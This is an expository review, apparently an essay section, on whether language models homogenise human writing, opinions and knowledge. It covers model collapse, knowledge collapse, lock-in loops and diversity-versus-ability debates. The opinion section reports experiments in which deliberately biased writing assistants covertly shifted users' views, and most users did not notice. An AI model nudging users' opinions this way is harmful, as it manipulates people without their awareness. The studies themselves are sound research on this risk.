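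Narrowing is not inevitable when people and models create together. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, of GPT models, or of both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most diverse at first but became less so. The mixed network's stories started about as diverse as the human-only network's, gained the most diversity and ended as the most diverse of the three. A single-round experiment would not have shown these changes. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies more generally for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and people.

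### Outside the laboratory

If millions of people now take their ideas from the same few models, public writing should have become more alike since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Liu and Shu looked for this change in 575,000 answers on eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Answers on the Super User site seemed to converge when measured with DeBERTa, an embedding model that researchers have used for this purpose. Their average similarity rose by 1.62 standard deviations of its usual monthly variation.

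Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test in which they replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length from any of the sites and any month. This removed all information about topic, author and date, yet similarity still rose by 1.90 standard deviations, because answers had become longer, from 103 words on average to 109. The result was the same on the Unix & Linux site, and none of the three embedding models found convergence on the technical sites once they accounted for length.

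Their reanalysis of 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit had a similar result. Liu had earlier found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The placebo reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals, and the difference disappeared in the corrected measure. Left-wing and right-wing users did move closer together between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT appeared.

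These results undermine one kind of evidence for convergence but do not show that people's ideas are as varied as ever. People who now take technical questions to a chatbot may have stopped visiting Stack Exchange, so the data could be missing those chatbots affect most. An average over a whole site would also hide a change among a minority of heavy users.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring individuals in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*. They studied research grants from two large American funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and confidential proposals from two universities. For each abstract, they estimated how much of the text a language model had modified, then measured how much the project differed from those the same funder had supported the year before.

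Qian and colleagues compared each scientist's grants with the same scientist's other grants, which rules out the explanation that conventional scientists use AI more. When model use rose from a low level (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th), a project's distinctiveness fell by about 5 percentile points at the National Science Foundation and about 4 at the NIH. Wording alone probably does not explain the drop, because having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed their distinctiveness.

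Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that AI made the projects more conventional. Scientists might write their bold proposals themselves and let a model draft the routine ones. NIH proposals with high model use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding, so applicants would have little reason to avoid models even if using them narrowed research.

*AI and jobs* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers as a similar case, in which individuals gain but their collective range narrows. But the papers date back to 1980 and the analysis covers every kind of AI, including traditional machine learning, so it is little help in judging the effects of chatbots.

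### Opinions

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen randomly, access to GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote alone. Among the 27 who relied heavily on the model, the proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher than among those who wrote alone. The other 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without access.

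The contrast between heavy and light use is less informative than it looks, because people chose how much to use the model. Those with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let it write. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 would avoid this problem. The essays also show only what people wrote, which may be more neutral than what they think.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a post about whether social media is good for society, then asked them for their opinion. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

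People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its view in their posts, an effect of half a standard deviation. In the later survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effect on survey answers was smaller, about 0.2 standard deviations whether the assistant favoured or opposed social media. Most participants did not notice the bias. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30 percent found them unbalanced.

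A newer pair of experiments, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), confirms that such assistants can change opinions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives the details:

- In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect.
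- In the other, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. People with the assistant, which now ran on GPT-4, moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and the control group did not move.

Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

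These experiments show that a model can move opinions, but opinions can move without becoming narrower. If everyone shifts half a point towards "yes", people disagree as much as before. Opinions do narrow if people who start further from the model's position m move further towards it. In the simplest case, each person moves the same fraction w of the distance:

new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × m

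Suppose each person moves 20 percent of the way toward the model's position (w = 0.2). If the model is at 4, someone at 1 moves to 1.6 and someone at 5 moves to 4.8. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.2, and the group's standard deviation also shrinks by 20 percent. But this happens only if everyone's model leans the same way. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, two groups used assistants that leaned in opposite directions, and the groups moved apart.

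The researchers also made their assistants far more partisan than a commercial chatbot is likely to be on a political question. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. On nonpolitical subjects, though, ordinary models can be just as one-sided without being instructed to be, as when they compare time to a river. If models influence people similarly on those subjects, they could narrow what people think of, but none of these experiments tested that.

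### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro, who found that three models make closely correlated forecasting errors, also tested whether those errors had reached people. The test used 179 questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Spiro compared the community's forecast just before November 2022 with its forecast in early 2023 and estimated the equation

change in forecast = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

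The second term is needed because people and models can both move towards the truth as news arrives. The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction (correlation 0.20), but b₂ was only 0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models' forecast had been 20 percentage points higher than the community's, the community would have moved about half a point towards it, or about one and a half points at the upper end of the interval. The forecasts also did not become less varied.

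Spiro warns that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The timing is a more serious problem. The second forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Spiro got the models' forecasts in 2025 by querying systems such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The result is therefore almost no evidence of what happens when forecasters use models every day.

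Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, since the forecasters were much more accurate. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a failed crop rarely have that advantage.

Spiro then compared which subjects people and models tended to misjudge. The two patterns were similar across five subjects before ChatGPT (correlation 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro suggests that models learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, the danger is that they confirm errors people already make. This is plausible, but five subjects and 60 later questions are too few to establish it.

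### Do users resist?

Defenders of AI assistance can point out that people edit AI text, disagree with it, personalise their tools and consult other sources. But the writers Röttger and colleagues studied left most AI paragraphs unedited. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, warning some of them how AI might change their text did not reliably change how often they edited it.

Disagreeing with the assistant offers more protection. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. The effect was also smaller among people who spent longer on their posts, though they may have differed in other ways. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift even among the roughly 30 percent of people in their first experiment who accepted no suggestions. This suggests that reading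 a suggestion can be enough to cause a shift, although the comparison with the control group is not fully random because these people chose to ignore the assistant.

Personalisation could help if it gave people different ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas. It suggests that stories converge because everyone gets the same assistant, not because AI help always makes stories more alike. An assistant that adjusts only its tone for each user might still give everyone the same explanation.

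The experiments are least informative about the effect of other sources, because they study one person using one assistant for a few minutes (about six in Jakesch and colleagues' study). People ordinarily have other sources, so the experiments may exaggerate a model's influence. They may also understate it, because people who use a chatbot every day for years see far more suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only over the short term, so their work doesn't show whether the shift fades or builds up.

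*The convergence paradox* raises a different objection, that collective diversity is a statistic about a set of texts, not about any person's mind. A hundred people could submit similar stories even if each could imagine many others. The objection is right about the story experiments but weaker against the surveys of opinion, which asked people what they believed after they had finished writing.

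### The sense of what is real or possible

Sourati and colleagues' review gives the broadest account of the worry that models narrow thought itself, and it mixes findings with forecasts. It reports that models' text is less varied than people's, that text people write with a model takes on the model's framing, and that the writers' opinions can shift the same way. It also cites a study in which people who used a model to write essays remembered less of what they wrote. Most of these findings are about effects within a single task.

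The larger claims in the review by Sourati and colleagues are predictions that people may come to treat the step-by-step reasoning of chatbots as the correct way to think, and may stop valuing intuition or association. To show what could be lost, they note that Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. But the review cites no evidence that using a chatbot moves anyone from one way of grouping to the other. Among their open questions, Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack longitudinal studies" of how reasoning changes with sustained use.

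None of the experiments on writing and opinions measured users' ontological assumptions, such as whether people can have obligations to a river or where the boundaries of a person lie. Sourati and colleagues' review doesn't describe such a test either, though one may exist. Haghighi and colleagues' concern that AI systems limit what people consider possible is therefore based on the systems' output, not on measured effects on users.

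The closest evidence concerns perception and stereotypes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or happy. They then saw the answer of a biased AI system, which was not a language model. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the system disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 percent when it agreed, and the study reports that their judgements became more biased. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, character descriptions from GPT-3.5 strengthened or reversed the gender stereotypes in participants' choices of traits. Both studies suggest that people adjust their immediate judgements to fit an AI system's. Neither examines basic assumptions about what exists, which people may hold much more firmly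 than first impressions of faces.

A direct test would have to follow people for months. Researchers could recruit people from communities with different views of rivers, persons or ancestors, and measure those views before giving anyone a chatbot. The Alive scale that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to models would suit this, because thousands of people have already answered it. Tasks that reveal assumptions indirectly would be even better. Participants could group animals, draw a tree, or list every question they would ask about a failed harvest.

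The researchers would then randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that regularly reasons from other views of reality, or a web search tool, and let them use it for their own purposes. A group with no AI would be useful but hard to maintain now that so many people use it. At the end, and again some months later, everyone would repeat the tasks without any tool.

The spread of answers is the most important outcome, and measuring it takes more people than measuring a shift in the average. With an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a study needs about 390 people per group to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the average. It needs about 700 per group to detect a 10 percent fall in the standard deviation, if the answers follow a bell curve. The researchers should also ask participants to explain a view they do not hold,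 because a survey of beliefs would not detect a loss of that ability. For example, someone might still believe, as they did before the study, that a river is only a water supply, but no longer be able to say what a neighbour means by owing the river something.

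## Could the narrowing build on itself over time?

If most chatbots blame drought for failed harvests, much of what people write about harvests next year may blame drought too. Developers will train new models on some of that text, and other people will learn from it. The narrowing could accumulate over the years even if each year's change is too small for an experiment to detect.

Researchers have described two feedback loops that could make the narrowing build on itself. In model collapse, models that learn from other models' output lose rare cases, whether or not anyone reads that output. In knowledge collapse, people stop looking for rare knowledge because common knowledge has become easier to get. Even a chatbot that was never retrained could cause knowledge collapse, so cleaner training data could prevent model collapse without preventing knowledge collapse.

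### Models that learn from models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. The paper distinguishes early collapse, when models lose rare cases, from late collapse, when their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Chance alone can cause early collapse. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 accounts of a failed harvest, one of which blames a beetle. The model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new accounts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the beetle. If so, a model trained only on the new accounts could not learn that explanation, and neither could any later model in the chain. The chance of losing it is also 37 percent if both sets contain a million accounts and the beetle still appears only once in the first. If the process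 continues for long enough, only one explanation remains. Real models also make errors, which can speed up this loss.

To test this, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

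The process is more severe when each model's output replaces all earlier text, which does not happen on the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error grew with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones.

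They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. After n generations, the extra error is proportional to

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n, if new data replace old data
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if new data accumulate

After ten generations, the first sum is 10 and the sum for accumulating data is about 1.55. The second sum never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less.

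Average error can stay low even when a model loses rare features. In another experiment, with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulating data kept major differences, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. The children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment could not show whether the models lost variety found in human writing.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. One researcher may call any increase in error a collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure as long as the training data still includes human text. They calculate that with as much text as exists online, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. They do expect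 models to lose some rare cases, which can vanish long before total collapse, but they can't say how many or how quickly.

Later theory is also mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in well-behaved models, but that some other models still collapse severely. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, which is much less serious than making it produce nonsense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) emphasizes keeping a high enough share of real data.

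### Several models instead of one

These experiments follow a single line of models, but on the real web many models are trained on one another's text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, by Damian Hodel and Jevin West (December 2025), tests whether having several models helps. The experiment is about model collapse, although the title uses the term "knowledge collapse".

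Hodel and West divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among identical copies of a small model, using 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies in different runs. Each copy trained on its share and then generated the same amount of text. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally again, and repeated this for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

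Over the first two or three rounds, a single model did best because it had all the data to itself. Over ten rounds, a group of four had the best average. With a larger model, the best number of models after ten rounds rose to 16. Groups of 16 small models started badly but improved over time, while single models got steadily worse. Replacing 10 percent of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the errors but barely changed the best number of models.

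Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text like its own but can learn from a model that started with different text. This is a good reason to want models with different training data. It is a weaker reason to want more companies, because the copies in the study started with separate pieces of text, whereas real developers train on much of the same text. The study also measured prediction errors, so it can't show whether the groups preserved more explanations or ways of reasoning.

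### When common knowledge is cheaper

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether people who choose their sources sensibly would protect rare knowledge. Peterson's simulation works as follows:

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve with fairly wide tails. The middle represents common knowledge and the tails represent rare knowledge.
2. In each round, each of 25 people can buy a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper one from an AI source, or do nothing. The AI source covers only the part of the curve within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, so it omits about 40 percent of the truth.
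3. The 100 most recent samples, from both sources, make up public knowledge. The program smooths them into a curve.
4. People earn more the further their sample moves the public curve toward the true one. Samples from a neglected tail can therefore pay well.
5. Nobody knows the payoff in advance. People estimate what each source is worth and, after each round, adjust their estimates 5 percent of the way toward the latest results.
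6. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives. It assumes that the public curve covers everything there is to know and searches only within that range.

Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap:

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

| Price of the AI source | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
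|---|---|
| Same as the full source | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

A 20 percent discount more than doubles the distance. Peterson writes that a 50 percent discount makes it 3.2 times as large, but the distances in the table give a ratio of about 4.4.

The most important assumption is that each generation mistakes what it inherits for the whole truth. Without new generations, the tails of public knowledge become thinner but the problem does not worsen over time, so this does not meet Peterson's definition of collapse. How often the generations change makes little difference. Peterson suggests generations could also represent layers of AI use, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited pages.

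The result also depends on how much the AI source leaves out. If it covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, the effect is minimal. Learning speed matters too, because people who quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable will pay for it even when the AI source is heavily discounted.

Collapse is probably less likely with real chatbots than with this AI source. The simulated source can never supply rare knowledge, whereas Gemini 3 usually named the same few physicists but could name dozens more when someone kept asking. Chatbots can also make rare knowledge easier to get, for example by translating an article from Tamil. On the other hand, people may have less reason to look for unusual ideas than they do in the simulation, because every sample from the simulated tails is true, while many unusual explanations of a failed harvest are false. Peterson shows that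 knowledge collapse is possible even among people who respond to incentives, but the simulated distances are not forecasts.

### When the advice is good

Peterson's AI source is harmful because it is incomplete. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how accurate advice could also deplete shared knowledge. For example, a farmer who digs up some soil to decide what to plant learns about one field, but also learns something about the valley that the neighbours can use. If an AI system gives good advice about the field, the farmer may stop digging. The farmer is better off, but neither the neighbours nor the AI system gets new information about the valley.

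In the economists' model, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on their own learning. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back, and that AI systems may increasingly create general knowledge themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated data in an extension of the model, where some shared knowledge survives but people still learn less than they would without the advice.

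People may also correct an AI system that fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation based on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not benefit a population, because copiers rely on others to keep knowledge up to date. The paradox held when people could copy an AI system, but disappeared when they could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This protection works only when people notice the failure, as a farmer would notice a dead crop. If everyone compares time to a river, nothing goes visibly wrong to prompt them to relearn.

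### Beliefs that pass back and forth

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. Users express their beliefs to a chatbot, and its developer trains on what they wrote. The chatbot then repeats those beliefs, and users take them as independent confirmation, so they count the same evidence again and become more confident. Qiu and colleagues call the result lock-in, meaning that a belief has become too entrenched to reverse.

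In their mathematical version, a group fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Here N is the number of users plus one for the model, λ₁ is how much the model trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the model. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product is 0.25 and the group reaches the truth, but with a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 and the group does not.

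Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so even a large group may not pass this threshold. The theorem also does not establish how far from the truth the group ends up. If users' early mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out in a large group, and the final belief could be only slightly wrong. Lock-in is more dangerous when users start with the same mistake, because it does not cancel out.

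In a simulation using ordinary language, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and the authority they repeatedly consulted. The authority knew only what the group believed. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. Since one model played every part and nobody received new evidence, the result may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano revises opinions more than how people do.

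Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, the archive that supplied the questions for *Artificial Hivemind*. It contained 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the diversity of those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster when a GPT version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

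The trend in diversity turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1 percent of users, version changes seemed to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

The data show what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. A new model version might also attract people with different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and would like to see randomized experiments.

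### Signs of either loop so far

Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more distinct claims than older ones in most of the model families they tested. This is evidence against model collapse already being dominant, since collapse should reduce the number of distinct claims. It doesn't prove that training on generated text is harmless, because larger datasets and better training could be masking some losses.

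Developers also filter the web pages they train on, choose what synthetic text to generate and often add retrieval, which raised the diversity of claims in the same study. But retrieval can create its own loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) warns that a model may retrieve its own earlier answers from the web. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article around its list. A detector of AI text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films.

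The amount of AI text online is growing quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than five million web pages and estimates, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors, that about 24 percent contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It includes pages where a model only edited text based on a person's ideas, so the share of pages whose ideas came from a model is presumably lower.

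These figures are closer to the experiments in which data accumulate than to those in which generated text replaces everything. But AI text appeared on only 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. Sites like these, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's, may well contain unusual practical knowledge, so an average for the whole web could understate the risk to rare knowledge.

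More AI text does not always make writing more uniform. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewriting made news coverage more varied where it had been fairly uniform, and less varied where it had been diverse. The rewrites also left out some of the original articles' information. In one comparison, rewrites by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped named entities, such as people and places, at more than twice the rate of human adaptations. A collection of rewritten articles can therefore score higher on diversity while containing less information from the originals.

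The relevant question for knowledge collapse is whether people are abandoning human sources. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies Google's AI Overviews, which answer a query above the search results. Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024, and only later in Germany and France. The paper compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions, and makes a similar comparison with French.

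Visits to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who saw an AI Overview was probably larger, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not show a summary for every search. The data end in December 2024, so they don't measure how much people rely on such summaries now.

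Other sources show similar declines with less certain causes. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that direct and search visits to news publishers fell after May 2024, though direct visits were already falling. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes only suggestive evidence that ChatGPT reduced Wikipedia's readership. By contrast, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities became more active after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

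People may still be seeking out rare knowledge even though visits have fallen. In another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, the Wikipedia articles that lost the most readers after ChatGPT's release were those most similar to what ChatGPT would write. Readers may have stopped visiting only the pages that a chatbot could replace, much as Peterson's simulated people pay for rare knowledge when they see its value. That would slow knowledge collapse if enough people keep writing and updating the pages. The same study also found evidence that editing had declined, though it was weaker than the evidence for the drop in readership.

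## When is agreement among models a loss?

A shrinking range of answers does harm only if some of the lost answers were worth keeping. Often none were, and in those cases users need models to agree.

### The case for agreement

Two parents who ask a chatbot how much paracetamol to give children of the same age and weight should get the same dose. If the doses differ, one child may be in danger, and neither parent can tell which. Consistency is also a matter of fairness. Two farmers who describe identical fields and ask whether a drought payment covers them should not get different answers by chance.

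Some of the variety that post-training removes is mistakes, and pushing for variety can bring mistakes back. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) gave models general instructions to make their answers differ. On questions with a single correct answer, five responses then contained about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. They warn that pushing for variety could also lead a model to misrepresent historical events.

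An answer can also mislead by giving weak explanations too much space. Suppose rain gauges in the valley recorded the driest year in a century and soil tests were normal. A reply that gave drought, soil and seed policy a paragraph each would be more varied than one that said only "drought", but it would represent the evidence less accurately.

Agreement can count as evidence if the sources could have disagreed. If three independent advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 98.5 percent of the time. If they always copy one another, their shared answer is right only 80 percent of the time.

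The best answer for each person who asks may not be best for the group. Suppose the evidence makes drought 70 percent likely to be the main cause of the failed harvest, soil 20 percent and seed policy 10 percent. A model that always answers "drought" has a 70 percent chance of being right. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its probability has only a 54 percent chance (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Each resident is more likely to get the right answer from the first model, but if everyone hears "drought", nobody has much reason to test the soil.

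### Critics and rival theories

Kirsten and colleagues trace the case for diversity to philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, who argued in 1990 that a community can correct distortions that no member could eliminate alone. A scientist can recheck a measurement without help, but it usually takes a critic with different assumptions to notice one that the whole laboratory shares. Longino also thought the community had to respond to its critics, so by her standard a wide range of answers does little good if nobody argues about them.

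Paul Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop rival theories even while the accepted one was doing well, because some evidence against a theory is hard to recognize without a rival. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. People had watched it for decades, but they recognized that it conflicted with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics only with the help of a rival theory that explained heat as the motion of molecules.

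Neither argument settles how much disagreement a community needs, or for how long. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2010 with a simulated community of scientists who choose between methods and learn from one another's results.

### Settling too early

Zollman's scientists face a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, in which they learn how well an option works only by using it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) uses a simple version in which one option succeeds half the time and the other slightly more often.

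Suppose three doctors know that an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients. A new one cures 60 percent, but they don't know that. Each has a weak hunch that the new one is better, equivalent to having seen it cure three out of five patients. Each tries it on ten patients and will continue only if, combining the results with the hunch, the doctor estimates its success rate at 50 percent or more.

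The new treatment happens to cure six of the first doctor's patients, six of the second's and two of the third's. If the doctors share their results, each counts 14 cures in 30 patients. With the hunch added, the total is 17 out of 35, or 49 percent, so all three return to the old treatment. Nobody uses the new one again, so no later result can correct the mistake. If they keep their results private, the third doctor has 5 out of 15, including the hunch, and stops using the new treatment, but the other two each have 9 out of 15 and continue with it.

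The chances of these outcomes follow from the true cure rate of 60 percent.

| After ten patients each | Results shared | Results private |
|---|---|---|
| All three give up the better treatment | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| At least one gives it up | 9.7% | 42% |

Doctors who share their results are far more likely to all abandon the better treatment, but if they keep their results private, some patients are more likely to miss out on it. The doctors would do best to work separately for a while and then compare results. Zollman calls this transient diversity. In the simulations, groups whose members saw only their neighbours' results found the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw everything. Stubborn initial opinions also helped, but combined with poor communication they kept some groups from ever agreeing. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise point out in *How Should We Promote Transient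 Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms behind diversity do harm when they delay consensus on a successful theory.

The danger is greatest when the options are hard to tell apart. If the new treatment cured 80 percent of patients, shared results would lead all three doctors to drop it only about once in 19,000 times.

Real cases of too much communication doing harm are also hard to find. Zollman's example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and on the usual account this led researchers to abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's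 paper and found that researchers had apparently dropped the idea already. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. Radomski and colleagues doubt that the history of science offers better examples.

The model still shows that agreement among chatbots could be harmful where people's choices produce the evidence. If every farmer in the valley hears "drought" and pays for irrigation, nobody learns whether treating the soil would have worked better. Identical weather forecasts are less of a problem, because whether it rains doesn't depend on what people believe. Agreement can do this harm even when the advice is good. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available.

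### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make the bolder claim that *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers try to find a point with a high value. Each solver has three step sizes. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the points that far ahead, in that order, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

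Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls this expert homogeneity. A user who consults only the three top-ranked chatbots could have a similar problem.

However, the random teams gave up very little ability. In one run, the best solver working alone averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. A team that swapped a leading AI model for one that often gets facts wrong would give up much more.

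Hong and Page also proved that a random team from a large enough pool beats a team of the best individuals, assuming that every solver sometimes fails, that some solver can improve on the result wherever the search gets stuck, and that one solver is the best. Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. If there are six kinds of solver and an unlimited supply of copies, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always succeed together. The best fifty out of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails.

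Thompson adds that people are not copies. Ten identical algorithms told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, which ten people probably wouldn't do. This is a good objection to applying the theorem to hiring, but it is weaker against applying it to chatbots, because copies of one model are much closer to the theorem's clones, although random sampling gives them some variety.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random team, which suggests that randomness explained the random teams' success. But the score was a crude measure of diversity. It treats solvers that use the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though both check the same distances, so a team could get the highest score while covering few of the possible steps.

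*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values the point about randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability matters far more than diversity under realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the simulations, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when. That conclusion seems the most accurate of the three. Which matters more probably depends on the task. According to research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity counts for more when groups estimate a quantity, and ability counts for more in hard technical or mathematical problems.

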